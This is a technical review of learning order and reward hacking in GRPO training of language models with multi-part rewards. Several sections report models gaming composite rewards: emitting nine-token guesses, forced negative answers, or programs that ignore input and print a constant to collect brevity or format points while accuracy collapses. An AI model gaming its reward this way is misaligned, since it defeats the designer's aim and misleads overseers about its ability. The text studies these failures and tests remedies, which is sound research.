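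Clipping could favor a common option. It stops an update from pushing an output's probability further once that probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%. An option at 90% can't rise by 20%, because its probability would exceed 100%, so clipping limits only its decreases, at 72%. Clipping limits an option at 10% in both directions, at 12% and 8%. Random pushes up and down can therefore leave the common option with a net gain. This only matters when the algorithm takes several steps on the same batch of outputs, since the probabilities have not yet changed at the first step.

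This is the closest theoretical support for the tie claim, but it supports a version based on how common an option is instead of how simple it is. Among equally good options, GRPO favored the more common one. In a language model, short or loosely structured outputs may well be the most common at the start, in which case the two versions predict the same result. They predict different results when the simpler option is rarer.

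### Simplicity bias in supervised learning

Research on supervised learning offers another possible explanation, this one about simplicity. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the equations for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. The networks went through long plateaus followed by rapid improvements. They learn the correlations between inputs and outputs one pattern at a time, as the review *Neural networks* (2023) describes, starting with the strongest pattern in the data.

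These staircases look like the ones in reinforcement learning, and Schaul and colleagues note that the equations have a similar structure. But they warn that the cause differs, because low performance on a pattern doesn't slow the learning of that pattern in the same way in supervised learning. Supervised training provides the right answer to every example, however badly the network is doing.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gave networks several features that each helped predict the label. It measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. On its synthetic datasets, trained networks relied entirely on the simplest feature. Scrambling that feature reduced their performance to chance, while scrambling all the more complex features made no difference. Such experiments depend on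 knowing what the features are. According to *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023), earlier work used partly artificial data because it lacked a general definition of "feature". The paper supplies a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

A mechanism called gradient starvation can produce this reliance on one feature. According to *Gradient Starvation* (2020), once a network classifies an example correctly using a quickly learned feature, that example contributes little to further learning, and the other features get too little gradient for the network to learn them. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term, derived a version in which frequent features starve rarer ones. So even in supervised learning, the network may favor a common feature over a simple one.

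Gradient starvation depends on features being alternative ways to reduce the same loss. If a network can already tell two classes apart by color, it gains almost nothing by learning their shapes. A composite reward that scores format and correctness separately is different, because an output with perfect tags and a wrong answer still misses the correctness reward. Learning the format therefore doesn't remove the benefit of learning the mathematics. Gradient starvation is a closer analogy when several mutually exclusive formats receive the same reward. Once nearly all outputs use one of them, switching to another doesn't increase the reward, so the gradient toward the others disappears.

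The more basic difference is that simplicity bias concerns which function a network fits to the examples it is given, whereas the order in the two-component model depends on which outputs the policy samples. Both could affect the same training run. A language model might learn format before correctness because it already writes the tags more often than it gives correct answers. It might then satisfy the correctness check with a superficial pattern because that is the simplest function that earns the reward.

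### Predictions that differ

Reversing the starting rates would separate these explanations most clearly. Suppose fine-tuning gives a hard component a starting rate of 10% and an easy one a rate of 1%, with equal reward gaps and no conflict between the components. The two-component model predicts that the hard component will reach 50% about eight times sooner than the easy one. If optimizers favor simplicity as such, the easy component should still get there first, or at least much earlier than its starting rate implies.

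Varying the size of the reward gap would test this explanation. If the untrained policy succeeds at one component 10% of the time and at another 1% of the time, the rarer one should reach 50% first once its reward gap is more than about eight times the other's. The exact threshold would differ in a real language model, but it should change with the starting rates. Neither simplicity bias nor gradient starvation implies a threshold that depends on those rates.

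The control described earlier, training on the hard component alone, would help distinguish interference from a shared skill. The hard component would be learned more slowly in the combined run than alone if there is interference, and faster if there is a shared skill. If sampling is the bottleneck, adding demonstrations of the hard behavior should also shorten its delay sharply, as the drop in the ratio from 8.1 to 1.8 suggests. If the delay comes from the complexity of the function itself, most of it should remain, because demonstrations don't make the function simpler.

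When options are mutually exclusive and earn equal rewards, repeated runs from the warm start described earlier would show whether the policy commits early to one by chance or because training favors simplicity. If the policy starts out choosing one option more often than the others, GRPO's drift should make that option win, even if it is more complicated.

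## Does the same order appear in other training runs?

The two-component model predicts learning order from starting rates and reward gaps, without using simplicity. Training runs by other teams offer a rough check on it. Nobody designed these runs to test learning order, so the starting rates and reward gaps have to come from what each team published.

### Format as a stand-in for correctness

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared separate GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B as part of an effort to train models on mathematics without an answer key. One run gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and another gave 1 for any answer in a valid mathematical format, right or wrong. Accuracy on three benchmarks rose equally fast in both runs for about the first 15 steps, or roughly 1,900 questions, and more than 85% of the total improvement came in those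 steps. After that, the model trained on format alone barely improved, even after 100 steps, while the one trained on correctness pulled ahead.

Xin and colleagues conclude that early training consists mainly of learning the format. But they compare accuracy curves, and two runs can gain accuracy at the same pace for several reasons. Outputs also became shorter in both runs during the first 30 steps, so both models may have learned to ramble less.

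The format rates before and after training allow a rough check. On the benchmark MATH500, 87.3% of the untrained model's outputs had the right format and 61.7% had the right answer. After training on correctness, the figures were 95.0% and 74.0%. If a correct answer requires the right format, as Xin and colleagues assume, the share of well-formatted answers that were correct rose from 70.7% to 77.9%. Without that rise, better formatting would have lifted accuracy only to 67.1%, which is 5.4 of the 12.3 points gained. So by the end of the run, format explains a little under half of the improvement on this benchmark. (The split is approximate. With a different sampling method, the untrained model scored 50.8% on the same benchmark.)

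How far a format reward can replace a correctness reward also depends on the model. These are average accuracies on the three benchmarks, with the last column showing how much of the gain from correctness training the format reward achieved:

| Model | Untrained | Correctness reward | Format reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
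| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (further trained on mathematics) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

For the last two models, much of what the correctness reward taught was something other than format.

In these runs the two rewards never competed, because each model trained on only one of them. Xin and colleagues also trained models on format and length together. Outputs got shorter for 30 steps and then grew by 14% over the next 70, so it looks like the models learned format first and length second. But the reward gave positive points for length only to outputs in the right format, so that order was partly built into the reward.

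### Format at 100%, accuracy at zero

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book for practitioners, describes a more extreme version of the pattern, in which the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. Verma calls this a common complaint in online forums and explains that the model earns the reward it is able to get. The chapter names no model or run and gives no measurements, so it illustrates the pattern but is weak evidence for how often it occurs.

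Accuracy at exactly zero would also be an extreme case of a low starting rate, where the model can learn only the format, whether or not optimizers generally learn simpler components first. A scoring error could produce the same curves. Verma describes an evaluation in which a 512-token limit cut off outputs before the final answer, and a fallback rule took an intermediate number as the answer. This made the trained model look broken, but after the evaluation was fixed, it scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% for the untrained model.

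Verma also reports an actual run in which a model with 4 billion parameters learned to answer questions using a search tool. Its reward had five parts. The model earned reward for answers that overlapped with the correct one and for answers supported by the retrieved text. It lost reward for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed commands. Early on, the behavior scores and accuracy rose together. But between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of held-out questions with an exactly correct answer fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%, although the training score was about 0.50 and about 88% of answers counted as supported by the retrieved text.

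This run doesn't fit the easy-first pattern well, because useful learning came before the apparent exploit. Verma argues that the model had learned to collect the behavior rewards without answering correctly. He dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but his timeline shows the drop by step 1,000. Another chapter attributes the score of 0.50 to the answer-overlap reward alone. If that is right, the model kept earning the correctness component on its training questions while getting worse on new ones, which would be a failure to generalize.

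### A model that learned tool calls but not their format

The clearest counterexample is the tool-calling experiment by Liu and colleagues. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, sampling four answers per question, and repeated each setup five times. A response earned 1 point if it had the required tags in the required order and 0 otherwise. It also received a correctness score from −3 to 3, depending on whether the model chose the right tools, parameter names and values.

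| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| Standard GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |

Without the division, the correctness reward during training rose even higher than under standard GRPO, but the format reward never improved. The model learned to choose tools and fill in their parameters, but not to produce a fixed sequence of tags. This fits the idea that the simplest part is learned first if "simple" means a high initial success rate, because correctness started well ahead of format. It doesn't fit if "simple" means a short rule that reliably gives a reward, since format was simpler in that sense and the model didn't learn it, on average across five runs.

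The reward gaps also differed, since correctness could change the total by 6 points and format by only 1. The difference in scale can't fully explain the failure to learn the format, because standard GRPO used the same rewards and learned it in most cases.

It could matter in combination with the missing division. If all four answers to a question are equally correct but only one has the right format, that answer's total is 0.75 above the group mean. If all four have the same format but one is fully correct and the others are fully wrong, the correct answer is 4.5 above the mean. Without the division, the update pushes the correct answer six times as hard as the well-formatted one, whereas with it both have an advantage of 1.73. The division therefore gives format a full-sized signal on questions where correctness doesn't vary. The division made no difference to the order in the two-component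 model, but that model covered a single prompt, and this effect arises from comparing prompts.

This might also explain why format fell to 0% instead of staying at 5%. If the two starting figures describe the same outputs, at least 73% of the untrained model's correct responses had the wrong format. Rewarding correct responses would then mostly have reinforced the wrong format, and the format reward would have done little to counteract this.

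Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, but the scale of the correctness reward combined with the missing division could also explain it. Rescaling correctness to run from 0 to 1 and training again without the division would help decide between the two explanations. If the model then learned the format, the second explanation would be the likely one.

A model can also lose a format it already uses if its outputs grow too long to complete it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. On 320 held-out questions, the share of its outputs with a properly stated answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Outputs had grown from 136 tokens to the limit of 256, so most stopped before giving an answer. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely for that reason. The model got 65.7% right among the roughly 35 questions it still answered, but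 that sample is too small to show whether its legal reasoning had improved.

### Length rewards in opposite directions

Models often quickly learn to control the length of their outputs. Xin and colleagues tested a reward that added an output's length, as a fraction of the maximum, to its correctness score. Outputs grew so fast that by step 54 the length limit was cutting off 52.9% of them, and accuracy fell sharply.

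Liu and colleagues rewarded the opposite behavior in a mathematics experiment. They gave DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model earned nearly the full length reward within about the first 100 of 500 training steps, while its correctness reward dropped at first.

One model learned to write more and the other to write less, so a preference for short outputs can't explain both results. Starting rates don't obviously explain the second one either. On four of the five benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, the untrained model was more likely to be correct than to stay within the limit:

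| Benchmark | Within 4,000 tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.0% | 84.3% |
| AIME | 8.5% | 29.8% |
| AMC | 32.5% | 62.0% |
| Minerva | 48.6% | 38.4% |
| Olympiad Bench | 29.9% | 44.1% |

With equal reward gaps, the two-component model would predict that correctness reaches most thresholds first. The comparison isn't exact, because the benchmarks allowed 32,000 tokens per answer and training allowed only 8,000. Some answers that count as correct in the table would have exceeded the training limit, so correctness probably started lower in training.

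Even so, the two-component model gives each component its own adjustable number, which applies to all prompts. This suits length reasonably well, since a model that learns to check its work less often will write shorter answers to nearly every question. It suits correctness poorly, because learning the right step in a geometry problem may not help with a probability problem. Correctness may also have had little room to improve. Accuracy on MATH was 83.6% after GRPO training, slightly lower than before.

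### Cutting trees before learning to conserve them

An experiment outside language models, which used only one kind of reward, shows a similar order. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed an agent on a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees and gave it 1 point for each tree it chopped. New trees appear more often when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees left, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. An agent therefore earns more reward over the long run if it chops less when trees are scarce.

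The agent learned continuously, with no grid resets. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything. It then became good at chopping but kept chopping even when only one to three trees remained, which wiped out the trees on most grids and left it with almost no reward for a long time. Later it stopped chopping when few trees were left. By the end it left the trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more.

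Shah and colleagues measured this by testing saved copies of the agent on grids with a fixed number of trees, comparing each copy with a random agent and with one that always goes for the nearest reward. They plot one randomly chosen run and report the same pattern with other random seeds. They trained a single policy on 256 copies of the grid at once, so the grid copies don't count as independent runs. They had not released the code by June 2024, according to *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024).

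"Chop whenever possible" is a shorter rule than "chop only when at least seven trees are standing", so the order fits a preference for simple rules. But the agent's experience would produce the same order without that preference. While the agent was bad at chopping, it nearly always saw about ten trees, so chopping more was the right thing to learn. It could learn that overcutting was harmful only after it chopped well enough to cause a shortage.

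Starting some of the grids with only one to three trees would distinguish between the explanations, because the agent would experience scarcity from the beginning. If it still spent a long phase chopping indiscriminately, the simplicity of the rule would be a more plausible cause.

### What predicts the order

The runs differ in which component was simpler, and in what sense:

| Run | What came first | In what sense it was simpler | Starting rates | Reward gaps |
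|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues, format or correctness | Same accuracy gain from either | Format has a shorter rule and started higher | Known, not equal | Equal, in separate runs |
| Verma, format example | Format | More common at the start | Correctness near zero | Not given |
| Liu and colleagues, tools, no division | Correctness | More common at the start, but with a longer procedure | Known, not equal | 6 for correctness, 1 for format |
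| Liu and colleagues, length limit | Length | Short rule, reliably rewarded | Known approximately, not equal | Equal |
| Shah and colleagues, trees | Chopping freely | Shorter rule | Chopping rare, scarcity almost absent | One reward for both |

Initial success rate predicts the order better than rule length or output length. Rule length predicts the wrong order for tool calling without the division, and output length can't explain why some models quickly learn to write more. Initial success rate fits the tool-calling run and explains why a model with zero accuracy learns only the format. It seems to predict the order less well when both components are fairly common at the start, as in the length-limit run.

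Two properties of a reward component best explain the order across these cases. One is how much the component contributes to reward differences between answers to the same prompt, which depends on both its success rate and its reward gap. The other is how well a change learned on one prompt carries over to other prompts. Changes in format and length usually carry over well, which would explain why they so often come first even if the optimizer has no preference for simplicity. Correctness can still come first when its reward gap is much larger and few answers have the right format, as in the tool-calling run.

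This explanation comes from looking back at a handful of runs, so it needs a test on new ones. A researcher could train a separate copy of a model on each component alone for ten steps, then measure how much each copy's success rate rises on prompts it hasn't trained on. If the explanation is right, a model trained on both components should usually learn the one with the larger rise first, even if that component started with a lower success rate or has the more complicated rule.

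## Does training end on the easy part or only begin there?

A policy that learns the easy part of a reward first may later learn the hard part too, or it may never do so. A policy may also learn the hard part first and then lose it. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studied where training ends, using a small mathematical model and language models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters.

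### Guessing and solving

The mathematical model has two yes-or-no rewards, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. For a single prompt, the policy chooses among three actions, which in this example amount to rambling, guessing and solving. Each action has fixed chances of satisfying the two components:

| Action | Correct and brief | Correct only | Brief only | Neither |
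|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guessing | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Solving | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

The compatibility $\eta$ is the chance that an answer satisfies both components. The primary success rate $\rho$ is the chance that solving produces a correct answer in the remaining cases.

Li and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers every symmetric rule $f$ for combining the two rewards, meaning that correctness alone gets the same reward as brevity alone. The rule must also give more reward for one satisfied component than for none, and at least as much for two as for one. An equal-weight sum meets these conditions. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO's average update drives the share of guessing towards 100%, whatever the starting shares.

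Guessing wins because it has the higher expected reward. Its lead over solving is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\bigl(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\bigr)$$

where $f(1,0)$ is the reward for a correct answer that isn't brief and $f(0,0)$ the reward for an answer that is neither. Both actions are correct and brief equally often, so that case cancels out. In the remaining cases, guessing always satisfies one component, while solving satisfies one only with probability $\rho$.

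Suppose that $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and each component is worth 1 point. Solving is correct 91% of the time and guessing only 10%. Yet guessing averages 1.10 points and solving 1.01, a difference of $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.09$, because a guess always gets at least the point for brevity.

That small difference decides the end state from any starting point. Once rambling has nearly disappeared, the mean reward lies between 1.01 and 1.10, so only guessing has an above-average reward, and the exact policy gradient makes it more likely, however rare it is. GRPO's standardized advantages don't change the outcome, since a higher reward still means a higher advantage within a group. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of concentration to the objective. Any mixture of guessing and solving has a lower expected reward than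 guessing alone, so maximizing expected reward eventually eliminates solving.

"Easy" here means reliably rewarded, and the proof doesn't depend on how short or simple an action is. At $\rho = 1$, which the theorem excludes, the two actions earn the same reward, and the one that is more common at the start wins, regardless of which is simpler. Li and colleagues simulated this tie with sampled groups of eight answers. When guessing started at 42% and solving at 28%, guessing won all 300 GRPO runs. When the two started equally common, guessing won about half of 1,000 runs.

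### Solving first, guessing last

Li and colleagues also simulated the case with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, starting from 50% rambling, 5% guessing and 45% solving. Solving became more common at first, but guessing later displaced it.

The exact policy gradient shows why. The mean reward starts at about 0.51 because half of the outputs are rambling, which gets no reward. Guessing and solving both get a push equal to their share of outputs times their lead over the mean. Solving is far more common, so its push is $0.45 \times 0.50 = 0.225$, compared with $0.05 \times 0.59 = 0.030$ for guessing. Solving therefore takes over most of the probability that rambling loses, and guessing shrinks to roughly 1%. As rambling disappears, the mean rises to about 1.01 and solving loses its advantage. The reward for guessing is still 0.09 higher, so guessing grows, very slowly at first because it is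 so rare. It reached 99% after 19,637 updates with the exact gradient and after 10,235 with GRPO.

In this case, the policy learned the harder part first but ended on the easy part. The starting policy shaped the order, and expected reward determined where training ended. An early rise in correctness or format therefore doesn't guarantee that training will end there.

If the designer had stopped this simulation while the policy was mostly solving the task, the policy would have been correct about 91% of the time. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends early stopping in image generation for a similar reason. Adding a human-preference reward to an automatic check of the image's contents delayed shortcuts such as leaving out the background, but these could still become dominant with enough training.

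### Language models trained on a sum of two rewards

Li and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen and Llama models for 500 steps on the equal-weight sum of correctness and one auxiliary reward. Some of the auxiliary rewards were compatible with correctness. One rewarded mathematics responses that stayed under a length limit (200 tokens for the two smaller Qwen models), and another rewarded programs that used less than 60 milliseconds of processor time.

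Other auxiliary rewards were almost or entirely incompatible with correctness. One rewarded negative final answers, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5% of the problems. Another rewarded programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

The table compares these runs with training on correctness alone. The mathematics scores are the share of individual answers that were correct, and the programming scores are the estimated chance of solving a problem in at least one of four attempts.

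| Model and task | Before training | Correctness alone | Sum with compatible reward | Sum with incompatible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 6.8% | 31.0% | 11.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 4.9% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 54.4% | 70.8% | 57.9% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 49.9% | 76.7% | 26–29% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 55.1% | 76.6% | 55–62% | 6.1% |
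| Qwen3-1.7B, programs | 17.6% | 32.5% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, programs | 45.9% | 59.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |

Training on the sum did worse than training on correctness alone in every row. Many of the models had stopped attempting the task. With the brevity reward, the smaller Qwen models wrote a bare answer of about nine tokens, which was right only as often as a guess. With the reward for negative answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote a little pseudo-reasoning and ended with a negative number. In the programming examples Li and colleagues show, the model's program ignored its input and printed a constant.

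The two smaller Qwen models' starting scores in mathematics understate their ability. Their outputs averaged 479 and 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so the limit probably cut off many solutions. This is why their accuracy could rise above its starting level while they learned to guess. Training on correctness alone is a better baseline than these starting scores.

The order varied between models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the auxiliary behavior rose first and correctness then fell, even though correct answers were almost ten times as common as negative ones at the start. This fits the earlier suggestion that models learn a change early if it carries over easily between prompts.

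The 30-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern as the simulation. With the reward for negative answers, its accuracy stayed within about 2% of the correctness-only run for most of training and then collapsed to 4.4%. With the brevity reward, its median output fell from 586 tokens to 9 early on, then rose again and kept oscillating, so the final accuracy of 57.9% depends on when training stopped.

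Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar collapse with equally weighted rewards for correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, a Qwen3-4B model's total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while its accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. But with the same reward, the average accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B, a base model with much lower accuracy, rose from 8.5% to 15.9% on three mathematics benchmarks, so an equal-weight sum doesn't always make a model worse at the task.

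### Did training give up a better-paid option?

Theorem 1 doesn't support the sacrifice claim, because guessing is the better-paid option in the model.

Most of the language-model results fit the theorem. After training on correctness and brevity, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was brief 100% of the time and correct 20.7% of the time, for an average of 1.21 points per answer. The model trained on correctness alone would have scored 0.70 points under the same reward. Li and colleagues also trained a version that received credit for brevity only when its answer was correct. It was right more than twice as often as the first model, which guessed, but would have scored slightly less, at 1.14 points.

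One pair of Llama runs is an exception. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the brevity reward using both the plain sum and a more elaborate formula, which gives exactly the same advantages as the sum when both rewards are yes-or-no. The two runs should therefore have differed only by chance. With the plain sum, the model learned to reason within the 128-token limit and stayed correct 55–62% of the time. With the other formula, it ended on bare answers that were correct 26–29% of the time. At least 93% of the answers were brief in both runs, so the total reward was at least 1.48 in the first run and at most 1.29 in the second. As of step 500, the second run had settled on a behavior that received less reward than one the same model could learn.

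The mathematical model can't reproduce this result because it has no action for a short worked solution. A solution that was always brief, and correct 60% of the time, would earn 1.6 points, more than guessing or solving. If the model included such an action, the exact gradient would eventually favor it.

Yuan and colleagues propose that runs miss the better option because of "shortcut lock-in". Once short, well-formatted wrong answers dominate, few groups contain a correct answer, so the model rarely gets a signal to return to solving. Their benchmark scores offer some support. The Qwen model trained on the fixed sum averaged 37.5% for accuracy, 94.4% for format and 94.2% for length. Another run, which kept giving more weight to components that had recently improved, scored 51.2%, 95.6% and 95.5%. Because it scored higher on all three, its weighted total would be higher under any positive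 weights. These are benchmark scores rather than training rewards, but they suggest that training on the fixed sum had missed a policy with a higher reward.

It is harder to tell whether such a loss is permanent. The exact gradient eventually moves the policy away from a lower-reward option, as in the earlier example of exclusive formats, but *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can take a long time. In the paper's example, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The policy first moves to the action with reward 0.9 and needs more than 7,000 updates to leave it. If the two better actions swap starting probabilities, the policy gets close to the best action within 100 updates. A language-model run of 500 steps could therefore end before the policy leaves a lower-reward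 option, making a temporary loss look permanent.

### Is the optimizer only maximizing the reward it was given?

One objection to calling these results failures is that the optimizer worked correctly. The designer's reward scored a brief wrong answer as highly as a long correct one, and training usually found the behavior that scored highest under that rule.

Li and colleagues' definition of hacking allows for this. They judge the combined reward against a separate true reward, which represents what the designer values. The combined reward exhibits hacking if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than some other policy. The optimizer can therefore work perfectly and still produce hacking, because the combined reward differs from the true one.

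Whether guessing counts as hacking in the mathematical model depends on that aim. If only correctness matters, it counts whenever $\rho$ is above 0. If the true reward gives correctness the weight $w_P$ and brevity the weight $w_A$, it counts only when

$$\rho\,w_P > w_A$$

In the example above, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, solving earns a reward of 0.83 and guessing earns 0.19, so a policy that guesses is a clear failure. Guessing would be acceptable if the designer really valued a brief wrong answer as much as a long correct one.

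The objection is right about the cause in most of these runs, which can be explained without any bias towards easy behavior in the optimizer. The reward is still flawed, since hardly anyone who adds a brevity bonus wants nine-token guesses. The brevity runs are better evidence of this problem than those with negative answers, where the auxiliary reward was planted deliberately as a flaw. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a smaller weight on brevity often only delayed the collapse.

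### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each action, whereas a language model's answers all share parameters. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) shows that even simple policies with shared parameters reach the best action from any starting point only under extra conditions.

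It also uses GRPO's average update instead of updates from individual samples. The basic policy gradient still reaches the best action when it learns from samples, and *Small steps no more* (2025) proved that this holds for any constant learning rate if no two actions have the same reward. That proof doesn't cover GRPO. Li and colleagues' simulations with sampled groups matched the average update, but covered only the tie at $\rho = 1$ and $\eta = 0$.

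The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence takes. With $\rho = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.8$ and a start of 80% rambling, 1% guessing and 19% solving, guessing took about a million updates to reach 99%, roughly 100 times as many as in the earlier simulation.

The theorem covers only one prompt, with a fixed $\eta$ and $\rho$. A training set mixes problems the model nearly always solves with problems it almost never solves. The model could get more reward by writing short solutions to the easy problems and guessing on the rest, but it would have to learn to tell them apart. If it learns a single habit for all prompts, training on the hard ones may lead it to guess even where solving would give more reward.

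Finally, the theorem leaves out the KL penalty. *Rate or Fate?* shows that such a penalty can replace a complete collapse with a stable mixture that depends on the reference policy. In the three-action example, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each action's starting share by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its expected reward, and rescales the shares to sum to 1. Guessing ends with a 99.9% share when $\beta = 0.01$ but 21% when $\beta = 0.1$, because the larger penalty outweighs guessing's small lead in reward.

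A penalty strong enough to prevent guessing can also prevent learning. Li and colleagues trained the Qwen models on correctness and brevity at two penalty strengths. At $\beta = 0.01$ the models still collapsed into guessing, and at $\beta = 1$ they barely changed, with the smaller model's accuracy rising only from 6.8% to 7.3%.

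## How can a multi-part reward be written so that the hard part is learned?

A model can fail to learn the hard part of a reward for two reasons. In the brevity experiments, a bare guess scored higher than an attempt to solve the problem, so longer training only reinforced the guessing. In other cases, the wanted behavior scores highest, but the model produces it so rarely that training makes almost no progress. Reweighting the components or making the easy one conditional can change which behavior scores highest. Demonstrations and curricula help the model reach the highest-scoring behavior but don't change which one it is. Normalizing each component separately does a little of both.

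Li and colleagues tested several remedies on the same models and data, with their brevity reward and their reward for negative answers. The table gives pass@4, the estimated chance of solving a held-out problem in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | Qwen3-1.7B, negative | Qwen3-4B, brevity | Qwen3-4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
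| Correctness alone | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Equal-weight sum | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 4.0% | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| Each component normalized, then added | 15.1% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 2.1% |
| Constraint with an adjustable weight | 14.0% | 3.5% | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| Reward only for satisfying both | 14.2% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Easy component counts only if the answer is correct | 45.3% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

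Only the last rule kept accuracy close to that of training on correctness alone in all four cases. Each of the other combinations lost most of that accuracy in at least three cases.

### Giving the hard part more weight

The most obvious remedy is a larger weight for the hard component. In the model of guessing and solving, let $w_P$ be the weight of correctness and $w_A$ the weight of brevity. With $\rho$ again as the success rate of solving and $\eta$ as the compatibility of the two components, solving leads by

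$$(1-\eta)(\rho\,w_P - w_A)$$

and has the higher expected reward only if $\rho\,w_P > w_A$. If solving works 90% of the time, correctness needs just over 1.1 times the weight of brevity. If it works 20% of the time, correctness needs more than five times the weight.

These thresholds hold for the exact gradient and for Dr. GRPO. Standard GRPO has different ones, which Li and colleagues computed for groups of eight answers and components that no answer can satisfy together ($\eta = 0$). Converted into the ratio of $w_P$ to $w_A$ that training needs to end on solving, they are:

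| $\rho$ | Exact gradient | GRPO, 85% solving at the start | GRPO, 60% guessing at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | just over 1 | just over 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 | none up to 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | none up to 1,000 | none up to 1,000 |

Standard GRPO fails on hard problems at any reasonable weight on brevity because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group of eight answers contains one brief guess and seven long failures. The guess gets an advantage of 2.65 whether brevity is worth 1 point or 0.001, because the division cancels the weight. The weight matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer. If a tenth of outputs are attempts to solve the problem and a fifth of those succeed, 85% of groups contain no correct answer.

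One fixed weight also has to work for every prompt in the training set. A ratio of 1.2 is enough for problems that the model solves 90% of the time but far too low for those it solves 20% of the time. A ratio high enough for the hardest problems would make brevity almost worthless on the easy ones, where short solutions are most realistic. Since $\rho$ also depends on the model, a weight that works at one size may fail at another. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model kept solving problems when negative answers were rewarded, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on negative answers with the smaller model. A lower weight delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and only 2–3% correct ones.

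The run with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 also bears on the sacrifice claim. Under those weights, the collapsed model earned at most 0.13 points per answer. The same model trained on correctness alone was right 31% of the time, which would have earned 0.28 points. Training had moved the model to a behavior that earned less than half the reward of one it could learn, and the model was still there when the run ended. GRPO's insensitivity to the weight on hard prompts would explain this without any preference for simple outputs.

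Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, restores the thresholds of the exact gradient. But a weight that protects the hard component can leave the easy one with too little influence. In the tool-calling run without the division, correctness could change the total reward six times as much as format could, and the model never learned the format.

Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weights had little effect when they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with rewards for correctness and for staying within a 4,000-token limit. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight. With GRPO, the share of answers over the limit, averaged over five benchmarks, was 0.9% at length weights of both 1 and 0.5, and rose only to 2.1% at 0.25. They conclude that lowering a weight has no effect until it is low enough to offset the difference in difficulty between the rewards.

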